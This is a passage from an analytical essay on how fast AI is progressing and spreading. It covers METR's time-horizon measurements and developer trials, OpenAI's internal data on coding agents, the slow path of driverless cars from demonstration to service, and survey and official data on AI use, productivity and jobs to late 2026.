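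The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. When they could, most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterward, they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI than without (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Sixteen people is a small sample, and the result applies to tools that are now nearly two years old. The gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times is still relevant, because most claims about time saved by AI come from asking its users.

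A model with a one-hour horizon probably slowed the developers down because they knew their code very well. METR's tasks need little background, so that AI and people start on equal terms. A two-hour task is one that takes a newcomer, such as a freelancer, two hours, and an expert on the project may need far less. When METR compared contractors with its own staff on a few problems in its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A fix that takes a maintainer 15 minutes could therefore count as a task of anywhere from 75 minutes to four and a half hours on METR's scale. When the maintainer can make the fix that quickly, writing a request, waiting for the answer and correcting it can easily take more time than the model saves.

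METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results on 24 February 2026. Developers who had also taken part in the first trial now needed 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits needed 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on the time either group needed.

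By then, however, many developers didn't want to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helps most, so METR thought the true time saving was likely larger than it had measured. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part.

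The result is weak evidence about time saved, but the refusals are fairly strong evidence of lasting change, because these developers turned down paid work rather than go back to working without AI. The refusals also make the experiment hard to repeat. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) mentions other methods, such as automated analysis of transcripts from coding agents.

### Work that a computer can't mark

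METR doesn't think an eight-hour horizon would let AI take over all jobs with an eight-hour day. Most jobs involve other people and have no automatic test of success, and the models METR tested did worse on messier tasks.

Even in programming, code that passes its tests can be far from finished. In August 2025 METR reported on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at 18 tasks from real open-source projects. The code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed passing attempts as a maintainer would and found none good enough to add to the project without changes. Some lacked documentation or tests of their own, and others were badly laid out.

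Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that the November 2026 update included tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticizes AI benchmarks, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

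The result of zero useful designs can't show how close the models came, because a nearly useful design and a hopeless one both score zero on a test with only one pass mark. The models could therefore improve a lot while the score stays at zero, and the score could then rise quickly.

There is good reason to expect slower progress on this kind of task, though. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and a computer can't reliably give one for a good research idea, whose value may take months to establish. The biggest open question about the time horizon is probably whether skills learned on tasks a computer can check carry over to tasks it can't. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, but the horizons differed greatly. It expects horizons across all paid work to range over several orders of magnitude, so AI might handle tasks that take people weeks in one kind of work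 and only minutes in another.

### Inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) used OpenAI and Google data on their agents' real work to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. He compared the length of task that each company's agents complete internally with 80% reliability (their 80% horizon) to an estimate of the same models' 80% horizon on METR's tasks. He based the estimates on the models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons forecast in *AI 2027* were 111 and 114 times as long as the internal ones.

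Naam also says the gap is growing. He put the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Twelve minutes seems absurdly short for agents that can write a compiler, but OpenAI's own results support it. OpenAI published them on 18 November 2026, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main numbers:

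| Time a person would need | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Two points are the minimum needed to draw a curve like METR's. With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two bands, the October results give a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% horizon is close to Naam's 12 minutes, given how rough the method is.

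The METR figure in his main comparison also looks about right. A gap of 33 times and an internal horizon of 12 minutes imply an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours. METR's 80% horizons have mostly been five to ten times shorter than its 50% horizons, so a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours should have an 80% horizon of four to eight hours. By the same reasoning, the 26.7 hours used for the larger gaps looks too high, unless another company's model is far ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

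Naam lists three objections to his argument, including that Epoch AI's index might not be the ideal measure to convert from. This matters less for the gap of 33, because METR's direct measurements lead to a similar figure.

Another explanation is that Anthropic may be far ahead. That could explain some of the larger gaps, which involve the best models available, but not a gap between how OpenAI's models perform on benchmarks and how the same models perform at work. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published comparable data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it.

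The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible. Researchers sometimes ask agents to fix things that nobody could fix, or to make an experiment work when the idea behind it is wrong. These tasks lower the success rate however good the agent is. If a fifth of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the agents' October success rate on the rest would be 58% for the shorter band and 44% for the longer one. The 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to about 44, which would close only a small part of the 33-fold gap.

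Familiarity with the code could explain much more of the gap. METR measures tasks by how long a newcomer needs. If OpenAI's estimates refer to a researcher who knows the company's code, its two-hour task might take a newcomer 10 to 36 hours, based on METR's comparison of contractors and staff. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to between about twofold and sevenfold. This correction is rough, because METR's comparison covered only a few problems and OpenAI's estimates come from an AI classifier that judges how long "a human" would take. It still suggests that Naam's gap exists partly because the two measures assume different familiarity with the code.

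This doesn't make the popular reading of METR's chart correct. The internal data come closer than the benchmark to measuring what an employer wants to know, which is how much of an experienced worker's day AI can take over.

The growth rate also depends on the reliability required. The same curve drawn through the March results gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes. That horizon grew 2.6-fold by October, doubling about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still very fast. The 80% horizon grew only from 13 minutes to 16, which gives some support to Naam's claim that reliable performance has improved much more slowly than the METR trend. But 16 minutes is far below the shortest task in the data, so small errors in the results can change the estimate a lot. If the October result for the shorter tasks had been 48% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would have been 26 minutes,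 twice as long as in March.

The results vary just as much by kind of work, even within one company and one profession. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, helps explain why researchers use agents so much despite these failure rates. People can step in, and more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band needed at least one intervention. If that was still true in October, when agents completed 35% of such tasks alone, agents and people together would have completed over 70%. An agent that needs a hint after three hours is not fully autonomous, but it may still save its user most of a day.

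OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is hard to reconcile with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, unless the qualifiers "well-defined" and "under human direction" narrow the claim considerably. Real requests are often vague, and the 35% includes only tasks that agents finished without help.

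The researchers' spending leaves little doubt that they find the agents useful. By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outsiders pay, and agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Because the company pays, these sums are a better measure of how much researchers use the agents than of how much the agents are worth.

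OpenAI's researchers still decide what to work on, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. In October, Google reported something similar about its own work in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models. The company found that AI was automating some parts of AI research while people remained involved, and that the research as a whole had not become significantly faster.

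## Driverless cars as a case of slow progress

Driverless cars took much longer than their makers promised, partly because nobody can undo a crash. A coding agent, by contrast, can be useful even if it fails one task in five, because its user can discard the failures.

Google started its driverless car project in 2009. By autumn 2010 its test cars had driven 1,000 miles without human intervention. The project became Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the public until October 2020, and then only in the suburbs of Phoenix.

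### What companies promised

In the years between, executives made confident promises with dates attached:

| Who and when | Promise | Deadline | On the road at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | No such trip |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Driverless taxis in large numbers in big cities | 2019 | GM's company Cruise had postponed its launch; Waymo had a few driverless cars near Phoenix |
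| Elon Musk, April 2019 | One million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | No Tesla robotaxis |
| Ford, August 2016 | A ride service using cars without steering wheels | 2021 | Nothing; Ford gave up in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, president of Lyft, September 2016 | Private car ownership all but ends in major US cities | 2025 | About 2,500 Waymo cars in five metropolitan areas |

The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a chart of 20 forecasts by industry executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that none of those had come true, even late.

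At the start of 2023 the industry looked close to failure. Ford and Volkswagen had just closed their joint venture, Argo, after spending $3.6 billion. Cruise was running about 32 cars in San Francisco, only at night and in good weather. It was losing $5 million a day, or over $150,000 per car, though most of that presumably went on development. Brooks had taken three Cruise rides in one evening and found them about half as fast as a ride with a human driver. One car stopped beside construction work, so he had to walk out into the traffic to get in.

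### Cruise and Waymo

In August 2023 California allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman there, and the impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It then tried to pull over, which is usually the safe thing to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

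Cruise did not tell regulators clearly about the dragging, and California suspended its permit three weeks later. GM stopped the service and gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. The order to take robotaxis off the streets applied only to Cruise, and Waymo kept operating, although the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) suggested that the order had vindicated the sceptics.

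Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024 and gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. It was providing over 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas in February 2026 (Waymo, 2026) and more than half a million a week by November. It operates in 15 US cities, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Its fleet has 4,488 cars, the number that *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports it recalled in November. About half of them are in the San Francisco area, which has more than 1,200, and Los Angeles, which has more than 900, according to Bloomberg estimates reproduced in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026).

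Growth has slowed since 2025. Tripling in a year means doubling in under eight months. In California, where Waymo gives most of its rides, the number of rides reached a record in September 2026 but was only 50% higher than in September 2025, a doubling time of about 20 months. These figures come from Hubbard's (2026) analysis of the state regulator's data, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) said the company was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026, and in November it was giving about half that many.

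Tesla is Waymo's most visible American rival. Its robotaxis in Austin carried human safety monitors for most of their first year, and the fleet there appeared to be driving without them only in August 2026, according to Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. Tesla announced its first million unsupervised miles in September. In December it claimed ten million autonomous miles, compared with Waymo's more than 200 million, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that Tesla's figure may include supervised driving. After Tesla came out ahead in Austin for one week, the Electrek journalist Fred Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo was still covering seven times as many miles a week as Tesla in late October.

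At the start of 2026, Amazon's Zoox was offering free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. China has large services, including Baidu's Apollo Go, which reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025.

### How safe the cars are

Waymo calculates that over its first 127 million driverless miles, it had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. The regulator's figures for California are more independent, but they don't compare Waymo with human drivers. Waymo reported 201 collisions there in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters of data. The count includes any contact, however slight.

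It is harder to show that the cars cause fewer deaths, because deaths are rare even with human drivers. In the US, a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven. If driverless cars were equally deadly, they would have about a 5% chance of covering 270 million miles without a death. So even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive about that far before anyone could be reasonably confident that it was safer, and Waymo is only now approaching that distance.

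### The arithmetic of reliability

A car that completes 99% of its trips without a serious error would have an 82% chance (0.99^20) of completing a 20-trip demonstration without one, so investors and journalists would probably see a car that works. A company giving half a million rides a week in such cars would have about 5,000 rides a week with a serious error.

Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9999% means cutting errors from one in a hundred trips to one in a million, a ten-thousandfold reduction. That takes about 13 halvings of the error rate, because 2^13 is 8,192.

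| Trips without a serious error | Serious errors a week in 500,000 trips | Halvings needed from 99% | Time if errors halve every year | Time if errors halve every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5,000 | 0 | | |
| 99.9% | 500 | 3.3 | 3.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 99.99% | 50 | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 99.999% | 5 | 10 | 10 years | 5.8 years |
| 99.9999% | One every two weeks | 13.3 | 13.3 years | 7.8 years |

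Progress towards a driverless service can therefore be slow even if the cars improve exponentially. Errors could halve every year for a decade while the public saw only test cars with someone behind the wheel. The halving times in the table are assumptions, since no company has published a consistent error rate going back to 2010.

Even the reliability in the last row may not be enough. A typical Waymo ride in California is 4.25 miles long, and human drivers cause about one death per 20 million trips of that length. If "serious error" meant a fatal crash, a 99.9999% reliable car would be about 20 times as deadly as a human driver.

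Testing for such reliability also takes many trips. To be 95% confident that serious errors happen less than once in a million trips, a company would need three million trips without a serious error. Waymo now completes that many in six weeks, but Cruise's 32 cars, at ten trips a night each, would have taken about 26 years.

### From a demonstration to a service

Most of the remaining errors come from situations that are individually rare. In 2025, an empty Waymo car tried three times to squeeze past a FedEx truck on Brooks's steep street in San Francisco while the truck's driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet. Brooks stood in the car's way each time. He believes any human driver would have understood the situation and turned around.

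Engineers can fix one such situation and still miss similar ones. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them in May 2026, after its cars had driven past ramp-closure signs into construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). It changed the software and returned to the freeways in late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed work area on US 101, and a day later another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California then barred Waymo from all freeways in the state, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). Waymo said the incidents on US 101 caused no collisions or injuries, but it paused freeway rides in every market. Days later it issued two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other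 over people directing traffic (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a fault in one is probably a fault in all of them. A regulator's permit decision can therefore stop thousands of cars at once, whereas taking away a bad driver's licence stops one driver. A robotaxi company is also liable for every crash its software causes, while crashes by human drivers are usually paid for by the individual driver or their insurer. The Cruise accident shows that handling one crash badly can end the business.

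Driverless cars share software, so it is also misleading to treat their errors as independent. A system that is very reliable on an average day can still fail across a whole city. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send staff a request for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

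Companies also have to prepare each city separately. Waymo planned to begin its launch in Germany by mapping the streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). The company then needs permits, depots and chargers, and it usually limits who can ride at first. San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa had Waymo cars for some time before the company let everyone use them on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

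Driverless cars still need people, although removing the driver was supposed to make taxis cheap. In California, Waymo's remote staff helped cars that had stopped 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about four times per 100 rides. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs, such as closing a door that a passenger left open. Its California cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. Alphabet's division for newer businesses, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion that quarter on revenue of $372 million. Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's share of the loss, but nothing in these figures suggests that robotaxis cover their costs yet.

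### Brooks's own predictions

Brooks wrote most of his 2018 predictions in the form "no earlier than". He was trying to lower expectations, and many readers thought he was a pessimist.

| Brooks's prediction, January 2018 | Earliest date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A dedicated freeway lane for driverless cars | 2021 | Right, but he now thinks he was too optimistic, since nobody is building one |
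| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Right |
| Such services in 10 major US cities, using cars that people also drive themselves | 2025 | Right |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Probably right: Waymo is in 15 cities |
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city that picks up and drops off anywhere | 2032 | Wrong by about eight years, though he disputes it |
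| Driverless taxis on every street of Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York | 2035 | Open |

The outcome of the fifty-city prediction may be closer than he expected. In January 2026 he thought Waymo would double from five cities to ten that year, and would then have to quintuple in 2027 to reach fifty and prove him wrong. Instead it tripled to fifteen, and tripling again in 2027 would bring it to 45.

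Brooks accepts that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" the one he predicted for 2032. He doesn't fully count it, because remote staff help the cars and because the cars will stop in fewer places than human drivers will. The objection about stopping places is fair, but the one about remote staff is weaker. In 2019 he defined driverless as having no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely", and Waymo's staff give the car instructions rather than steer it. He wrote that companies were believed to need such help every few miles, but the California figures work out at one stop with remote assistance about every 200 miles. Those figures may leave out help given to moving cars, but on the available evidence his prediction was too cautious.

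Brooks's more recent caution about Tesla already looks mistaken. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was not on a path to a real service and that the Cybercab, its car without a steering wheel, was years from realistic deployment. By December the Cybercab was operating in Austin and Dallas. Brooks was right to distrust Tesla's dates, but missed deadlines are poor evidence that a company will never deliver.

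### Wrong or early

Some of the old forecasts predicted too early a date. GM promised driverless taxis in big cities for 2019, and anyone in San Francisco could use such a service by 2024. The five-year delay was still enough to ruin GM's driverless taxi business. Other forecasts have been wrong so far. Most people can't buy a car that drives them anywhere without supervision, and private car ownership in American cities is not ending.

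A more careful forecast also went wrong on timing. In Interconnects' *Looking into 2023* (January 2023), the machine learning researcher Nathan Lambert expected driverless rides to spread to cities like Boston and New York in 2024. Neither city was among Waymo's markets on 1 September 2026. The obstacles were partly legal, since New York State law still required a person behind the wheel in 2025. Both cities are also much snowier than most of Waymo's markets, and Denver, its first really snowy one, only got the service in September.

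Lambert did better on San Francisco, where he predicted that Uber would start to feel pressure in 2026. Waymo's fleet there makes that very plausible, and Uber now offers Waymo's cars through its app in Austin and Atlanta. Gwern's prediction of no major progress by 2024 looks worse in hindsight, because Waymo's San Francisco service opened to everyone a month after his forecast ended.

The social effect is still tiny. Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Americans drive over three trillion miles a year, so Waymo's share is about 0.006%. If that share doubled every year, it would reach a tenth of American driving in about eleven years.

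### What carries over to other uses of AI

Systems other than cars also have a gap between a demonstration and a dependable service. Any system that has to work unsupervised will meet rare situations that its makers did not test, and a handful of good examples can't show how often it fails. Faults shared by every copy of a program are also a problem for these systems, perhaps a bigger one than for cars, since millions of people may use the same model on the same day.

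Waymo started running its cars before they could handle every situation, by limiting where they went and keeping staff on call to help when needed. OpenAI's researchers get useful work from coding agents in much the same way, by stepping in when an agent gets stuck.

Driverless cars are a poor guide to how fast people will take up AI that works only with text, images or code, because such AI mostly doesn't involve physical danger, street maps or city-by-city permits. A chatbot can reach a new country without anyone mapping it, and a wrong answer usually injures nobody.

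The biggest difference is that a coding agent can retry a failed task, whereas a car that hits someone at a junction can't try again. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time, each attempt is independent, and a test catches every failure. Nine attempts would then be enough for 99.9999% reliability, because the chance of all nine failing is 0.2^9, or about one in two million. Retries help less than this in practice, because real attempts are not independent, and METR found tasks that a model never solved however often it tried.

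Some software agents take actions they can't reverse, such as transferring money, deleting records or sending a confidential file to the wrong person, and often no test would have caught a mistake beforehand. Although these tasks aren't physical, driverless cars are a better guide to the pace of progress on them than coding assistants are.

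## What changed in work and the economy

The people who compared AI with Pong or early phones expected it to change society, and much of that change would have to appear at work. Very little of it had appeared by the end of 2024. Two years later, about half of American employees use AI at work at least occasionally, but most companies see no effect on their profits, and economists still disagree about whether many people have lost their jobs because of it.

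| Measure (US unless noted) | What it counts | Around the end of 2024 | Latest in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses using AI | Use in the previous two weeks, at first only "in producing goods or services", since November 2025 "in any of its business functions" | About 6% | 25%, on the broader question |
| Workers using generative AI | Any use for their job | 31% | 45% (May) |
| Employees using AI | Use in their role at least a few times a year | Between 21% (2023) and 40% (spring 2025) | 53% (August) |
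| Organisations whose profits AI has raised (worldwide) | Respondents' own judgement of its effect on earnings before interest and taxes | Under 20%, for generative AI only | 37%, for all AI |
| Labour productivity | Growth in output per hour in the third quarter, as an annual rate | 2.2% | 4.9%, but 2.4% over the whole year |

The 2024 figures are enough to reject the claim that AI would bring rapid, permanent change by 2024. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the main surveys for the Federal Reserve, and its growth rates imply that about 6% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in September 2024. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 2.2% that quarter (RTTNews), the same as its average since 1947. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites a McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw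 no tangible effect on their earnings.

The 2026 figures are harder to interpret, partly because the questions changed.

### What counts as using AI

The Census Bureau sends its business survey to 1.2 million firms in rotating groups. When it first asked about AI, in September 2023, 3.7% of firms said they used it, and by late 2025 about 10% did. The Bureau then broadened the question, which immediately raised the figure to about 18%, as Tabarrok (2026) points out in *AI and Employment*. The new wording therefore accounts for about eight points of the rise from 6% to 25%.

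The wording changed again on 19 October 2026. Because of an executive order, the bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the term used to be AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) gives all three versions. The latest figure, 25.0% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*), probably reflects the newest wording. It was only 0.4 points above the previous reading, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many people.

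If the question's newest wording didn't affect the answers, business use of AI has grown from about 18% to 25% in a little under a year, a rate that would double it in about two years. Under the original wording, it grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, fast enough to double in about 16 months. Both rates are much slower than that of METR's time horizon, which has recently doubled every 3.6 months.

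The headline figure also gives every firm the same weight, regardless of size. According to Allen, about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ more than half of all workers. In early October, about 41% of those large firms used AI, compared with 23% of the smallest. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI the previous winter had 32% of the employees. Use varies just as much between industries. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put use in May at 40% in the information sector and about 14% in retail.

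Surveys of workers give higher numbers. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* found that 53% of employees used AI in their role in August 2026, up from 21% in 2023 according to *How Americans are using AI at work* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026). But Gallup counts anyone who uses AI even a few times a year, and only 16% used it daily. Daily use is growing faster in relative terms, rising from 10% in August 2025 to 16% in August 2026, while total use rose from 45% to 53%. The August 2025 figures are from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*.

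Firms used to overestimate how quickly they would adopt AI, but recently they have underestimated it. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share of firms using AI to grow by over a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. The share is now 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months ago. This is some evidence against a plateau in business use, at least for now.

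### Time saved, profits and productivity

Most people who use AI at work use it for a small part of the week. In May 2026, workers used generative AI for 6.3% of all working hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of them, according to survey estimates in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026). If workers had turned all the saved time into extra output, AI would have raised output per hour by a little over 2% in total, or about 0.6% for each year since ChatGPT came out. The actual gain is probably smaller, because some of the time may have gone on longer breaks, and METR's trial in early 2025 found that experienced programmers could believe AI was saving them time while it slowed them down.

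A small share of workers reports most of the time saved by AI. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 adults for *AI and Time at Work* and found that 55% of workers don't use AI even once a month. Another 9% say it saves them eight hours or more a week, and they account for over half of all the hours saved. Averaged over the whole workforce, that group's savings alone come to at least 0.7 hours a week, or just under 2% of a 38-hour week. The total must therefore be higher than in the other survey, though both depend on people's guesses.

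These hours have added little to profit. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of McKinsey's annual survey of 1,719 people. Of those who use AI in their jobs, 80% said it had improved their own productivity. Only 37% of respondents said it had contributed to their organisation's earnings; Silicon Canals puts the previous year's figure at 39%. About 6% attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and called its effect significant, the same share as in 2025. The apparent doubling since 2024 is hard to trust because the earlier question covered only generative AI.

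Official productivity figures don't rely on opinions of AI, but they can't separate its effect from everything else. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated productivity growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026 at 2.1% (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), then raised the estimate to 2.4% on 8 December (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. This is an improvement, but it only brings growth back to about its post-war average.

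AI may have helped the recovery in productivity, but it probably didn't start it. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the speed-up to the beginning of 2023, and even that September, fewer than 4% of businesses were using AI to produce goods or services.

Revisions to the data make a modest effect even harder to find. In March 2026 the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, which helped raise average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. On average, the executives predicted that AI would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over three years, which is less than half a percentage point a year. If they are right, the gain could easily go unnoticed in the national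 figures until it had built up for several years.

AI's effect on investment is much easier to see. American spending on AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1% of GDP, according to the Goldman Sachs figures in Lichtenberg's article. This spending has already changed the economy, but a new data centre is evidence only that someone expects people to use AI.

### Jobs

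The two best-known employment studies seem to contradict each other. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, including software development, accounting and journalism. They asked about AI use in late 2023 and again in late 2024, then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers who had taken up chatbots with those who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

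"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects", a 2025 study of Danish workers, found that AI chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours in any occupation it covered. Its confidence intervals ruled out an average change of more than 1% in either. Users said chatbots saved them about 3% of their time, but only 3% to 7% of that gain showed up as higher pay.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reached a more worrying result in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, also from 2025. They used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work it could do, and tracked employment in each by age. To keep troubled firms from skewing the results, they compared exposed and unexposed jobs within the same firm in the same month.

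Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Young software developers did worst, with nearly 20% fewer employed by July 2025 than at the peak in late 2022. Employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in work that AI automates rather than work it mainly assists.

Both studies can be right. If workers under 26 hold a tenth of the jobs in an occupation, a 13% fall in their employment lowers the occupation's total by only 1.3%. Humlum and Vestergaard compared individual workers, a method that detects pay cuts better than it detects jobs that firms never advertised. Their data also come from Denmark, while the other study covers the United States.

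The American study's main weakness is the timing of the decline. Young developers' employment peaked in late 2022, when the newly released ChatGPT couldn't do much of a junior programmer's job. GPT-4, which came out the following March, had a time horizon of three and a half minutes. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic, and then interest rates rose sharply. Comparing jobs within a firm controls for a general downturn, but not for a firm's decision to stop training beginners because borrowing has become expensive. AI is a more plausible cause of the later part of the decline than of its start.

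Research published in 2026 gives some support to the finding about young people but shows little sign of wider losses. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers. They also found that young people had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, though this result was only just statistically significant. Goldman Sachs also finds higher unemployment among young technology workers than among technology workers as a whole.

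Most employers report no change from AI. In the winter of 2025–26, the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their total employment over six months. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% said not at all, 2.3% said it had gone up and 2.0% said it had gone down. The answers had been almost the same two years earlier. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment over three years, and the same share reported none on productivity.

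Both surveys count firms, so one very large employer cutting thousands of jobs would barely affect the results. Layoff announcements do include such cuts, but the total blamed on AI is also small. Lichtenberg reports that companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month.

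The announcements are a poor guide to the trend. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. AI's ability to replace workers is unlikely to have fallen so sharply in five months, so the figures must partly reflect what companies find convenient to say. They also leave out hiring freezes and jobs that aren't refilled, where the payroll study suggests the effects would appear. Goldman's model, which tries to include such effects, put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in June. At that rate, the loss over a year would be less than 0.1% of American employment.

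Goldman estimates that construction jobs connected with data centres have risen by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the usual trend. Lichtenberg warns against weighing this gain against the layoffs, because the two numbers measure different things and the construction jobs end once the data centres are built.

Forecasts of job losses have so far been much too high. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. Of the 2026 respondents, 39% expect a reduction within the next year. If they are overestimating by the same proportion as the 2025 respondents did, about 17% will report one in 2027.

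### Why gains may come late

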